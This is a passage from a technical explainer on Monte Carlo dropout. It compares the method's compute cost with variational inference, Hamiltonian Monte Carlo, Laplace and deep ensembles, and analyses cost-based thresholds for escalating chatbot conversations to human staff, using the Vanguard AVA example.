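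*Bayesian Conformal Prediction via the Bayesian Bootstrap* (2025) proposes a more ambitious alternative, treating dropout as an implicit bootstrap. The bootstrap refits a model to many resampled versions of the data and uses the variation between fits as the uncertainty. On this interpretation, each thinned network reflects a different view of the training data, though the paper concedes that dropping units at prediction time does not perfectly mirror training on different subsets. The gap is large in the one-weight example, where resampling the observations gives a spread of about 0.3 with ten observations and 0.01 with ten thousand, much like the exact posterior, whereas dropout gives 0.3 both times.

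If dropout is interpreted as an ensemble, it also matters whether the ranking of inputs by spread survives retraining. *Dropout Prediction Uncertainty Estimation Using Neuron Activation Strength* (2021) measured the correlation between the dropout uncertainties of two independently trained copies of a model. The correlation tended to rise as the number of passes increased from 10 to 100, and it fell as the difference between the two copies' dropout rates grew. The rate with the highest correlation varied between datasets. A message's rank therefore depends partly on the training run and the settings.

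The ensemble reading supports using the spread as a score if tests on labelled messages show that the classifier makes more mistakes when the spread is large. It gives no reason to treat a spread of 0.3 as a probability of error, or to expect unfamiliar messages to have a large spread. A company could use the test results to choose an escalation threshold without deciding whether dropout is Bayesian, but it would need to include out-of-scope messages in the test set to learn what scores they get.

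## What Monte Carlo dropout costs compared with full Bayesian neural networks

Gal and Ghahramani presented Monte Carlo dropout as a way to estimate model uncertainty "without sacrificing either computational complexity or test accuracy". It adds no parameters to store, and a network that already uses dropout needs no further training. But it multiplies the computation per answer by $T$, the number of passes through the network. The effect on the user's waiting time depends on the hardware.

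### How the alternatives work

**Mean-field variational inference** gives every weight its own Gaussian, so the network stores two numbers per weight, a mean and a width. Training adjusts both to bring the Gaussians close to the posterior. At prediction time, each pass draws a new value for every weight. Because the Gaussians are independent, the method can't represent cases where the data determine the sum of two weights but neither weight separately. Gal and Ghahramani add that such models take longer to converge. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, found the method promising on small image datasets but hard to get working on ImageNet or with recurrent networks for text.

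**Hamiltonian Monte Carlo** draws samples from the posterior itself. It treats the current weights as the position of a particle on a landscape where more probable weights lie lower. The particle gets a random push and slides, and the weights where it stops become the next sample if they pass a test that corrects for errors in the simulation. The computer simulates the slide in small steps. Each step needs the gradient of the loss over the entire training set, which takes as much work as one full pass over the data (an epoch) in ordinary training.

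Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, ran this method on a 20-layer image classifier for CIFAR-10, using 512 of Google's TPU chips. Each sample took 70,248 steps. They drew 290 samples in each of three runs, about 61 million epochs in total, and discarded the first 50 samples of each run. Ovadia and colleagues trained a similar 20-layer network in 200 epochs, so the same computation would have been enough for roughly 300,000 ordinary training runs. Izmailov and colleagues call the method impractical for most real uses and offer it as a reference for judging methods that need less computation.

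**The Laplace approximation** starts from a normally trained network. It measures how sharply the loss curves around the trained weights and centers a Gaussian on them, with the inverse of the curvature as its covariance. If a small change to a weight makes the fit much worse, the Gaussian is narrow in that direction. In the one-weight network from the previous section, the curvature after $N$ observations is $N$, so the standard deviation is $1/\sqrt{N}$, whereas dropout's spread did not shrink. This matches the exact posterior, but only because that posterior is a Gaussian. For a real network, the approximation describes the posterior around a single solution.

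The curvature matrix has an entry for every pair of weights, so a network with 110 million weights needs $1.2 \times 10^{16}$ entries, or about 48 petabytes at four bytes each. *Laplace Redux* (Daxberger, Kristiadi and colleagues, 2021) reviews ways to avoid storing the full matrix, and the accompanying software by default treats only the last layer as uncertain. If that layer connects 768 features to 381 intents, it has about 293,000 weights. Kronecker factoring approximates its curvature with two small matrices, of 768 × 768 and 381 × 381 entries. Together they hold 735,000 numbers, less than 1% of the number of weights in the network.

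The last-layer version also needs no repeated passes. For two intents, the Gaussian over the weights gives the gap between the scores a mean $g$ and a variance $v$, and a standard formula turns them into a probability:

$$P \approx \frac{1}{1 + \exp\!\left(-g/\sqrt{1 + \pi v/8}\right)}$$

With a gap of 1.5, as in the earlier Billing and Shipping example, Billing gets a probability of 0.82 if the variance is zero and 0.67 if it is 9. *Beyond Deep Ensembles* (2023) reports that the Laplace approximation has about the same running time and memory use as an ordinary network. But the last-layer version, like last-layer dropout, can't distinguish between messages if the earlier layers give them the same features.

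Deep ensembles do not compute a posterior. In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) train $M$ networks on the same data, each with a different random start and example order, and average their probabilities. Giving each network its own resample of the data made the results worse. They recommend $M = 5$, and their ImageNet results support stopping there, since the error fell from 22.2% with one network to 19.1% with five, but only to 18.7% with ten.

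The table shows these methods applied to a classifier with 110 million weights and 381 intents. Waiting time is given as a multiple of the time one ordinary pass takes. The lower figure assumes that all passes run at once, and the higher figure assumes that they run one after another.

| Method | Numbers stored | Training | Computation per answer | Waiting time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 110 million | 1 run | 1 pass | 1 |
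| Monte Carlo dropout, 100 passes | 110 million | 1 run | 100 passes | 1 to 100 |
| Dropout in the last layer only, 100 passes | 110 million | 1 run | Just over 1 pass | Just over 1 |
| Mean-field variational inference, 100 samples | 220 million | 1 run, slower to converge | 100 passes | 1 to 100 |
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, 720 samples | 79 billion | About 300,000 runs | 720 passes | 1 to 720 |
| Last-layer Laplace | 111 million | 1 run, plus a pass over the data | Just over 1 pass | Just over 1 |
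| Deep ensemble of 5 | 550 million | 5 runs | 5 passes | 1 to 5 |

The training figure for Hamiltonian Monte Carlo uses the ratio from the image classifier, so it is only a rough guide for a language model. Dropout needs far fewer resources than Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on every measure. Compared with an ensemble, it needs less training and storage but 20 times as much computation per answer.

### Running times in the original paper

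Gal and Ghahramani gave running times for two of their regression datasets, in seconds per split of the data. They compared dropout with probabilistic backpropagation, the method that came closest to dropout's scores in their benchmarks.

| Dataset | Dropout, including the search for τ | Dropout, training only | Probabilistic backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naval Propulsion | 276 | 95 | 220 |
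| Kin8nm (a simulated robot arm) | 188 | 65 | 156 |

Including the search for the noise setting, dropout took about a quarter longer on Naval Propulsion and a fifth longer on Kin8nm. Without the search, it took less than half the time.

The total times are similar partly because Gal and Ghahramani limited training to keep the running time close to that of probabilistic backpropagation, as they explain in a note from October 2016. Their results improved with ten times as much training. If time grows in proportion, that would take about 950 seconds instead of 95, more than four times the 220 seconds for probabilistic backpropagation. These networks also had fewer than 1,000 weights, so the timings are weak evidence about a language classifier, and they do not separate out the time taken to produce an answer.

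### What "constant running time" means

Gal and Ghahramani also wrote that the passes can run concurrently, "resulting in constant running time identical to that of standard dropout". No pass depends on the result of another, so a company could run 100 passes on 100 processors, or put 100 copies of the message through one graphics chip as a batch. If the hardware has enough spare capacity, the user waits about as long as for a single pass.

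The hardware still does 100 times the arithmetic. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), which tests networks that stand in for engineering simulations, also notes that parallel execution shortens the wait without changing the total computation. *UAT-LITE* (2026) applies dropout passes to pretrained language models and describes the overhead as linear in the number of passes.

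Monte Carlo dropout may also take longer to produce a result on a single chip. *Cost-Sensitive Uncertainty-Based Failure Recognition for Object Detection* (2024) measured an average of 35 milliseconds per image for an ordinary object detector and 190 milliseconds with Monte Carlo dropout on the same graphics card. A 190-millisecond delay would not bother someone typing to a chatbot, but it could matter in a car.

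Dropout passes and ensemble members can both run in parallel, but dropout needs less memory. All its passes use the same 110 million weights, while an ensemble of five has to hold 550 million.

### An example from a working chatbot

In *AVA*, Yu, Chen and Zaidi (2020) describe a chatbot that helps phone agents at the investment company Vanguard during client calls. It sorts questions into 381 intents using a version of the pretrained language model BERT with 12 layers and about 110 million weights. To measure its speed, they simulated ten users sending questions for ten minutes to a cloud machine without a graphics chip. The machine returned 8.9 answers a second, with one ordinary pass through the model per answer.

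The average wait was 1.1 seconds, mostly because each user shared the machine with nine others. At 8.9 answers a second, each question uses about 0.112 seconds of machine time. Yu and colleagues used 100 dropout passes in their uncertainty experiments. Running these in sequence would take 11.2 seconds for a lone user, assuming the machine is as efficient with one question as with ten. With ten users at once, each would wait nearly two minutes. Capacity would fall from 534 questions a minute to about five, and restoring it would take 100 machines.

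There are several ways to bring this down.

**Batching** sends the copies of a message through the network together, so the processor can fetch each weight from memory once and use it for all 100 copies. The time saved depends on how much of the hardware would otherwise be idle. Vanguard's test machine was already working on ten questions at once, so it probably had little spare capacity. If a graphics chip ran 100 copies in the time it needs for ten single passes, the same calculation would give about 1.1 seconds instead of 11.2.

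**Fewer passes** take proportionally less time, so ten passes would take 1.1 seconds. On CIFAR-10, Ovadia and colleagues found diminishing returns beyond five passes. However, their score measures the quality of the averaged probabilities. A chatbot that escalates when passes disagree needs more than five, as the earlier example of message B showed.

**Using dropout only in the last layer** saves the most computation. BERT's 12 layers have about 85 million weights, which the network applies to every token (a word or piece of a word), so a 20-token message needs about 1.7 billion multiplications. The last layer, which follows these 12, runs once per message and needs 293,000 multiplications, so running it 99 more times adds less than 2%. An intermediate option is to use dropout in the last three of the 12 layers. The first nine then run only once, for a total of 309 layer runs instead of 1,200.

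A smaller network also increases speed. When Yu and colleagues halved the number of layers and attention heads, the machine returned 18.1 answers a second, and accuracy on in-scope questions fell from 94.4% to 92.8%.

| Set-up | Machine time per question, in seconds |
|---|---|
| 100 passes, dropout throughout | 11.2 |
| 100 passes, dropout in the last 3 of 12 layers | 2.9 |
| 20 passes, dropout throughout | 2.2 |
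| 20 passes, half-size network | 1.1 |
| Deep ensemble of 5 | 0.56 |
| 100 passes, dropout in the last layer only | 0.11 |

### When an ensemble becomes cheaper

A company trains its classifier once but may answer millions of questions with it. In the engineering tests of *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates*, dropout needed one training run and 20 passes per prediction, while the ensemble needed five training runs and five passes per prediction. Dropout therefore took about a fifth of the computation to train but four times as much for each prediction. Engineers can change the number of dropout passes after training, whereas adding a sixth ensemble member requires another training run.

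Vanguard's figures allow a rough estimate of when Monte Carlo dropout stops saving computation compared with an ensemble of five networks. Yu and colleagues trained on about 18,100 questions for up to 30 epochs, or up to 543,000 training examples. Training on an example takes about three times as much computation as a forward pass, because the network also has to compute gradients. A full training run is therefore equivalent to about 1.6 million forward passes, and training the ensemble's four extra networks is equivalent to about 6.5 million. Dropout with 100 passes uses 95 more passes per question than the ensemble, so it uses up its training savings after about 69,000 questions. With 20 passes, this takes about 430,000 questions.

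The estimate assumes that all five networks start from the same pretrained BERT. This saves compute, but probably also makes the networks more alike, and so less useful for measuring disagreement. Pretraining each one separately would take much more compute. Yu and colleagues report that pretraining on company text took about a week per model.

Some methods try to get an ensemble from a single training run. The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) lists snapshot ensembles, which save the network at several points during training, and Masksembles, which replaces dropout's random masks with a small fixed set.

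### What the cheaper methods give up

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo should give the best results if closeness to the posterior were all that mattered. Izmailov and colleagues compared it with an ensemble of 50 networks, mean-field inference and a single ordinary network, on normal CIFAR-10 photographs and on copies corrupted by, for example, blur or noise. Agreement is the share of normal photographs for which a method picked the same label as Hamiltonian Monte Carlo.

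| | Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | Ensemble of 50 | Mean-field | Single network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, normal photographs | 89.6% | 88.5% | 86.5% | 83.4% |
| Accuracy, corrupted photographs | 70.9% | 77.0% | 75.4% | 71.0% |
| Agreement | (reference) | 91.5% | 88.8% | 85.5% |

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo was the most accurate method on normal photographs and also did best on film reviews, the study's only language task. On corrupted photographs, it did no better than a single ordinary network. The ensemble's predictions were closer to those of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo than mean-field inference's were, although mean-field inference has a Bayesian derivation and many researchers regard ensembles as non-Bayesian.

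The study also tested whether low confidence scores identify unfamiliar images. It measured the chance that a random unfamiliar image gets a lower score than a random familiar one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For photographs of house numbers, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo scored 0.88 and the ensemble 0.85, while a method designed to detect unfamiliar inputs scored 0.99. For photographs from CIFAR-100, which look much more like the training data, the three scored 0.86, 0.85 and 0.88 respectively. The main comparisons leave out dropout, so they don't show how much worse it does than Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. But they suggest that even an approximation of the posterior that takes a great deal of computation would be a mediocre detector of out-of-scope messages.

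Lakshminarayanan and colleagues compared ensembles with dropout on the regression datasets that Gal and Ghahramani had used. The ensemble had a higher log-likelihood than dropout on the energy data (−1.38 against −1.99) and the yacht data (−1.18 against −1.55), but its typical errors were larger (2.09 against 1.66 for energy and 1.58 against 1.11 for yachts). The comparison isn't quite like for like. Each ensemble member predicted a separate noise level for every input, while dropout used the same noise level for all inputs, and this difference may account for some of the gain in log-likelihood.

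Their test on unfamiliar inputs is more relevant to escalation. They trained networks on handwritten digits and then tested them on letters. Dropout was highly confident about some of the letters. Adding networks to the ensemble raised its predictive entropy on letters much faster than adding passes raised dropout's. For the same computation per answer, the ensemble was better at signalling unfamiliar inputs, but each added network required its own training run.

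Ovadia and colleagues ran the broadest of these older comparisons. The table gives median scores over many kinds and strengths of image corruption, with 128 dropout passes and ensembles of ten. The Brier score is the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer. The calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. Lower is better for both.

| | Ordinary network | Dropout | Last-layer dropout | Ensemble |
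|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score, CIFAR-10 | 0.425 | 0.349 | 0.416 | 0.299 |
| Brier score, ImageNet | 0.733 | 0.754 | 0.723 | 0.667 |
| Calibration error, CIFAR-10 | 0.127 | 0.034 | 0.136 | 0.037 |
| Calibration error, ImageNet | 0.102 | 0.043 | 0.071 | 0.032 |

Dropout cut the calibration error by more than half on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and roughly matched the ensemble on CIFAR-10. Its Brier score on ImageNet was slightly worse than the ordinary network's. The ensemble had the best Brier score on both datasets. Its size doesn't seem to be the reason, since doubling the number of filters in a single CIFAR-10 network brought no such improvement. But in a test on online advertising data, dropout had a better Brier score than the ensemble once the researchers scrambled more than 60% of the categorical entries.

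In the experiment closest to a chatbot, Ovadia and colleagues trained a small recurrent network to sort posts from ten internet newsgroups, then gave it posts from ten other newsgroups and sentences from an unrelated collection. Dropout, with only five passes, separated familiar from unfamiliar text more clearly than the ordinary network did, and the ensemble did best. Last-layer dropout, the variant that would have cut the Vanguard example from 11.2 seconds to 0.11, did worse than the ordinary network because it made more confident mistakes, especially on the unrelated sentences.

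Recent work mostly still favors ensembles over dropout. *Scaling Laws for Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (2025) states that ensembles tend to give better uncertainty estimates and are more robust when the model is wrong. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion but recommends either method for problems with many inputs, where an exact Gaussian process is infeasible.

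The July 2026 benchmark *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates* found the opposite with networks trained to predict how a car's bumper beam deforms in a crash. The ensemble of ten networks was more accurate, but it underestimated the uncertainty by more than a factor of two, measured by how often its intervals contained the true value. Dropout with learned rates achieved full coverage. It used 50 passes per prediction, compared with the ensemble's ten, but it trained in about 2.6 hours on a T4 graphics chip, while the ensemble took about ten hours on the much faster A100.

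The dropout intervals could have achieved full coverage by being wider than necessary. The designs also varied in only two respects, and the paper suggests that more varied shapes might make the ensemble's members disagree more. Customer messages vary in many more ways, so this result is weak evidence that dropout would beat an ensemble in a chatbot.

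## When uncertainty should send a conversation to a human

Gal and Ghahramani suggested passing highly uncertain inputs to a person, and gave the post office and a nuclear power plant as examples. They did not specify how uncertain an input has to be, and the two examples call for very different thresholds, because a misread alarm could do far more damage than a misread zip code, which delays a letter. A company that runs a chatbot has to work out its own threshold from the damage its mistakes would do and the cost of its staff.

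### Chow's rule

Chow gave the classical solution in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). Suppose a correct automatic answer costs nothing, a wrong one costs $c_m$, and a human answer costs $c_h$ and is always right. Let $\bar{p}$ be the probability that the classifier's top intent is correct. Answering automatically then has an expected cost of $c_m(1-\bar{p})$, and the chatbot should escalate when this exceeds $c_h$, or

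$$1 - \bar{p} > \frac{c_h}{c_m}.$$

If a human answer costs 2 and a mistake costs 10, the chatbot should escalate when the chance of error exceeds 0.2, that is, when the top mean probability is below 0.8. Answering has an expected cost of 1 at a probability of 0.9 and 3 at a probability of 0.7.

The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs. If a mistake costs 50, the threshold rises to 0.96. If a mistake costs less than a human answer, the chatbot should never escalate. The rule also needs less information than a full set of probabilities. Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues (2020), in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification*, point out that at a threshold of 0.8 it makes no difference whether the true probability is 0.88 or 0.96, because both are above it.

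Predictive entropy, which many systems use instead, can rank messages in the wrong order for escalation. Suppose one message gives its top intent a probability of 0.78 and a single other intent the remaining 0.22. Another gives its top intent 0.82 and spreads 0.18 evenly over 76 others. The entropy is 0.53 nats for the first message and 1.25 for the second, so a chatbot that uses entropy would escalate the second before the first. If escalating costs 2 and a wrong answer costs 10, it should escalate only the first. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* argues more generally that the right measure of uncertainty depends on the costs of the decision, so two companies may need different measures. Entropy is the right measure if the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct label, which is not the loss customers experience.

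### Why disagreement drops out of the calculation

Monte Carlo dropout gives $T$ probabilities for the top intent $k$, one from each pass. If we treat each pass as a plausible version of the truth, the expected cost of answering is the average over passes:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} c_m\,(1-p_{t,k}) = c_m\,(1-\bar{p}_k)$$

The expected cost depends only on the mean of the passes. If the averaged probabilities are right, two messages with the same averages should be handled the same way, even if the passes disagree more on one than the other. Messages A and B from the earlier example both have a top mean probability of 0.6, so answering either has an expected cost of 4. Both should go to a human, but a chatbot that escalates on mutual information would answer A.

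The repeated passes are still useful. Passes that contradict each other pull the mean prediction towards the middle, so the mean already reflects some of the disagreement. The objection is only to counting that disagreement a second time.

Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Proper Scoring Rules*, proved a version of this for ranking. To keep errors low at every level of escalation, the system should rank messages by expected loss, which combines model and data uncertainty. If every mistake is equally bad, the expected loss is one minus the highest mean probability. They also question judging measures of model uncertainty by how well they select inputs to reject, as many papers do, because those measures are not suited to that task.

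Experiments mostly favor total uncertainty over model uncertainty alone. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025) confirmed this on a dataset of forest types, where rejecting predictions based on total uncertainty worked best. *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Foundation Models with Singular Value Ensembles* (2026) found that the top averaged probability identified mistakes on ordinary test photographs better than mutual information did. For answers from language models, *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) measured disagreement between different models and found that adding it to a single model's uncertainty worked better than using either alone.

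### When disagreement may still help

The calculation assumes that the averages are right. As *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* notes, a decision can be optimal given someone's beliefs even if those beliefs are wrong. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule, for example, doesn't give the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors.

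A well-calibrated chatbot can still answer messages it should escalate. Suppose a wrong answer costs 10 and a human answer costs 2. For each of 1,000 messages, the chatbot's highest mean probability is 0.85, and it gets 850 right, so it is perfectly calibrated at 0.85. The dropout passes agree closely on half of the messages, and the chatbot gets 95% of these right. The passes disagree on the other half, and it gets only 75% of those right. Answering a message from the second half therefore has an expected cost of 2.5, which is more than the cost of a human answer. Escalating that half reduces the total expected cost from 1,500 to 1,250.

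A company can check whether the spread across dropout passes helps predict errors better than the mean probability alone by grouping labelled messages with similar means and comparing accuracy at high and low spread. If accuracy is the same, the spread doesn't help.

The calculation also fails for out-of-scope messages, such as the question about the weather, because no intent is correct for them. The classifier's probabilities hold at best for messages that are in scope. If $r$ is the chance that a message is in scope, the chance that the top intent is right is only $r\,\bar{p}$. With a top mean probability of 0.95, the chatbot should escalate if $r$ is below about 0.84.

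The classifier doesn't supply $r$. Let $s$ be the share of all messages that are out of scope, and let $L$ be how many times more common a message like this one is among out-of-scope messages than among in-scope ones. Then

$$r = \frac{1}{1 + L\,s/(1-s)}.$$

With $s = 0.05$ and $L = 10$, $r$ is 0.66, and a top mean probability of 0.95 becomes a 62% chance of being right.

Disagreement between dropout passes can substitute for $L$ if the passes disagree more on unfamiliar messages. Hofman and colleagues trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 and tested whether uncertainty could distinguish CIFAR-10 photographs from CIFAR-100 photographs. The mutual information of dropout passes was higher for a random unfamiliar photograph than for a random familiar one 83% of the time, compared with 86% for an ensemble. *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Foundation Models with Singular Value Ensembles* also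 found mutual information more informative for unfamiliar inputs, the reverse of its result for ordinary mistakes.

But dropout spread is only an indirect way to detect unfamiliar inputs. In *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026) note that the ideal detector is the ratio $L$, which depends on how common an input is, not on how unsure the classifier is of its label. In regression tests by Djupskås and colleagues, the dropout spread stayed flat away from the training data, so it would have been little use for detecting unfamiliar inputs there.

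Disagreement can also matter when the chatbot has a third option, such as asking a clarifying question. Suppose asking tries the customer's patience, which counts as a loss of 1. A message is ambiguous between billing and shipping, and the customer's reply would raise the chatbot's accuracy from 60% to 95%. The chatbot should ask, because the expected loss is then 1.5, against 2 for escalating to a human and 4 for answering at once. Another message has the same mean probabilities, but because its wording is unlike anything in the training data. If the customer's reply is just as unfamiliar, the chatbot has to escalate anyway, for a total loss of 3, so it should escalate this message immediately.

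Whether the uncertainty comes from the message or from the model matters less if the chatbot offers buttons, because a customer who taps "Billing" supplies the label either way. Buttons don't help when the request is out of scope and none of them fits.

### Risk-coverage curves

Researchers use the term selective prediction for letting a model decline some inputs. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, measure it by two quantities. Coverage is the share of inputs that the model answers, and selective risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. Write $g_i = 1$ if the chatbot answers message $i$ and 0 if it escalates, and $e_i = 1$ if its answer is or would be wrong and 0 otherwise. For $n$ messages,

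$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} g_i, \qquad \text{selective risk} = \frac{\sum_i g_i\,e_i}{\sum_i g_i}.$$

Lowering the threshold raises coverage and usually also raises the risk. Plotting one against the other gives the risk-coverage curve.

Suppose we sort 100 labelled messages by top mean probability and divide them into five groups of 20. From the most to the least confident group, the classifier makes 0, 1, 2, 6 and 11 errors. The total cost is again 2 for each human answer plus 10 for each mistake.

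| Messages answered | Errors | Coverage | Selective risk | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0% | – | 200 |
| 20 | 0 | 20% | 0% | 160 |
| 40 | 1 | 40% | 2.5% | 130 |
| 60 | 3 | 60% | 5% | 110 |
| 80 | 9 | 80% | 11.3% | 130 |
| 100 | 20 | 100% | 20% | 200 |

The cheapest policy is for the chatbot to answer 60 messages and send the rest to a human. The next group has an error rate of 30%, above the 20% at which a human becomes cheaper. Adding groups until the selective risk reaches 20% would be a mistake, because selective risk is an average over all answered messages and can stay below 20% even when the last group's error rate is higher. In this example, that policy has the chatbot answer every message, which costs as much as sending every message to a human.

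The ranking determines how much the company can save. If the classifier placed all 20 errors at the bottom, the chatbot could answer the other 80 messages without a mistake, at a total cost of 40. With a random ranking, the selective risk would be about 20% and the total cost about 200 wherever the company set the threshold.

Geifman and El-Yaniv ranked photographs by the ordinary softmax score and by the variance of the top class over dropout passes, with dropout in the last fully connected layer. The two rankings gave nearly identical error rates on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. On ImageNet at 60% coverage, where the model classified only the 60% of photographs ranked most certain, the error rate was 10% with the softmax score and more than 20% with dropout. *SelectiveNet* (2019) repeated the comparison on CIFAR-10 with 100 passes. At 90% coverage, the error rate was 2.89% with the softmax score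 and 2.92% with dropout.

Both studies ranked by the variance across dropout passes, which leaves out data uncertainty. Neither tested the mean probability across passes, the score Chow's rule uses. Their results are therefore evidence against escalating based only on disagreement between passes, but not against using the mean probability.

### Tuning a threshold or calculating it

A company can set the threshold by choosing the cutoff that works best on labelled messages, as in the table, or by calculating it from the costs, which gives 0.8. The first method only requires the model to rank messages well, but the second also requires its probabilities to be accurate.

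Suppose the chatbot is right on 90% of messages that score 0.99, 80% of those that score 0.95, and 65% of those that score 0.90. A company that tuned its threshold would escalate the messages that score 0.90. If it instead applied the calculated threshold of 0.8, it would answer all three groups, at an expected cost of 3.5 for each message that scores 0.90.

Calibration would fix the calculated threshold but do little for the tuned one. Any correction that always gives higher scores higher probabilities keeps the messages in the same order, so it doesn't change the risk-coverage curve. Rabanser and Papernot (2025) found in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* that temperature scaling, a standard correction that divides the raw scores by a constant, improved calibration but not the ranking. With a tuned threshold, Monte Carlo dropout is therefore worth its extra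 computation only if it ranks the messages better.

Tuning needs enough labelled messages. A group of 20 with a true error rate of 20% would show two errors or fewer about one time in five, so the third group in the table might not be worth answering. Geifman and El-Yaniv allow for this by searching for a threshold at which an upper bound on the error rate, rather than the observed rate, meets the target. With about 5,000 labelled CIFAR-10 photographs and a target of 2%, their method answered 84.7% of a separate test set with an error rate of 1.5%. The method guarantees the target with 99.9% probability if new inputs come from the same distribution as the labelled ones.

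### When the human can be wrong

Chow's rule assigns every human answer the same cost. Learning to defer is a framework that also takes the human's mistakes into account. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, state the best policy when a mistake costs the same whoever makes it and asking the human is free. For a message $x$ with correct label $Y$ and human answer $M$, the system should defer when

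$$\max_k P(Y = k \mid x) \;\le\; P(M = Y \mid x).$$

The left side is the classifier's chance of being right, and the right side is the human's. With several experts, the system should follow whoever is most likely to be right, according to *Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts* (2022).

Human time costs money in a call centre. Let $h$ be the human's chance of being right about this message. With the usual costs of 2 for escalating and 10 for a wrong answer, escalating has an expected cost of $2 + 10(1-h)$, so the chatbot should answer if $\bar{p} \ge h - 0.2$. The threshold is 0.8, the same as Chow's, if the human is always right, and falls to 0.7 if the human is right 90% of the time.

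Mozannar and Sontag list Monte Carlo dropout among the ways to estimate a classifier's confidence, but they object to training the classifier first and comparing its confidence with the human's afterwards. A small classifier that cannot learn everything should concentrate on the messages that humans get wrong, which it cannot do if its training ignores human errors. They therefore train the classifier and the deferral rule together, using records of the human's past decisions.

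Human error also changes the argument about disagreement between passes. Suppose the human sees only the text of the message and faces the same ambiguity as the model. For message A, on which every pass gives 0.6, even someone who knew the true probabilities would be right only 60% of the time. Escalating it would cost 2 and prevent no mistakes. For message B, the top probability on a single pass averages 0.94. If one of those passes gives the true probabilities, someone who knew which pass that was would be right 94% of the time, and escalating would reduce the expected cost of mistakes by 3.4. Only B is worth sending to a human, although the two messages have the same average probabilities.

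*Epistemic Reject Option Prediction* (Franc and Paplham, 2025) derives a general rule for when a system should reject an input. It defines regret as the gap between the model's expected loss and that of a predictor that knows the true probabilities. To limit regret, the system should reject an input when its model uncertainty, measured as expected regret, exceeds a fixed threshold. This is the right rule for a company whose staff can make up for what the model hasn't learned but can't work out what a vague customer means.

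In contrast, *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) assumes that a social media platform's AI sees only a post's type, while a human reviewer can see how harmful the individual post is. A review can therefore resolve uncertainty that would remain even if the AI had unlimited training data. A human agent who can open the customer's account or ask what they meant can similarly resolve some of this uncertainty, so total uncertainty is the better guide for escalating to such agents.

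Many companies need to limit both total errors and regret. Paplhám and colleagues proved that the best score for this is a weighted sum of data and model uncertainty, with at least as much weight on model uncertainty. The choice of score often matters less in practice than in theory. They tested 14 methods, including Monte Carlo dropout, on images that several people had labelled. On most datasets, the images with the highest total risk also had the highest regret. On two datasets where the two rankings clearly differed, combining a method's two estimates improved only slightly on the better one alone, because current methods separate the two kinds of uncertainty poorly.

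### Limited staff and waiting customers

A fixed cost per human answer also assumes that someone is always available. If staff can handle only 20 of the 100 messages in the table, the chatbot should escalate the 20 least confident and answer the other 80. This limit raises the cost from 110 to 130. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) describes an earlier method that minimises cost while keeping the share of rejected cases below a set limit.

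Demand and staffing also change during the day, so a limit that suits the average hour will create a queue in busy hours and leave staff idle in quiet ones. Suppose each customer waiting adds 0.5 to the cost of escalating another. With nobody waiting, the chatbot should answer if its probability of being correct is at least 0.8. With four waiting, a human answer costs 4 and the threshold falls to 0.6. With ten waiting, it falls to 0.3.

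Lykouris and Weng developed a rule like this for content moderation. Facebook reported in 2023 that it had about 15,000 reviewers for 60 billion posts a month. Their system sends a post for review when the loss a review could prevent exceeds the estimated loss from the added delay, which depends on how many posts of the same type are already waiting. Reviewers then take a post from the type with the longest queue, adjusted for how long that type takes to review. In simulations, this did substantially better than rules that ignored the queue. The analysis covers posts rather than conversations, and a customer who gives up waiting may be a greater loss than a post that stays up for another hour.

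If the chatbot hands over a message only when the classifier's confidence falls below a low threshold, it will answer many messages wrongly. A company may prefer to tell customers about the wait for a person and let them choose whether to wait. Some customers, such as those who ask for a person, should reach one however confident the classifier is.

### Thresholds that go stale

Geifman and El-Yaniv's guarantee, like a tuned threshold, depends on new messages resembling the labelled ones. Rabanser and Papernot treat a change in the inputs as a separate source of error in selective prediction, and better ranking on the old data doesn't remove it.

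Suppose a chatbot answers 600 of every 1,000 messages and gets 30 of them wrong. The company then launches a new product and receives 100 additional messages about it. If the classifier confidently assigns them all to old intents and gets 80 wrong, the selective risk rises from 5% to 16%. The number of escalations doesn't change, so the company can't detect the problem from the human queue.

Labels from escalated conversations won't reveal it either, because they cover only the messages on which the classifier was unsure. Lykouris and Weng describe the same difficulty in moderation, where reviewers label only the posts that the system selects for them. Their method reserves some reviews for posts whose labels would improve later decisions, even when the current decision doesn't justify a review. A simpler safeguard for a chatbot is to have staff check a random sample of the conversations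 it answered on its own. In the example, 200 checks would turn up about 31 errors instead of the expected 10, enough to show that the threshold needs resetting.

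## Tests of dropout uncertainty in intent-based assistants

The speed figures for Vanguard's chatbot come from a study mainly about escalation. Yu and colleagues compared dropout with two simpler methods for deciding which questions the chatbot should pass to a human, and Vanguard deployed one of the simpler methods.

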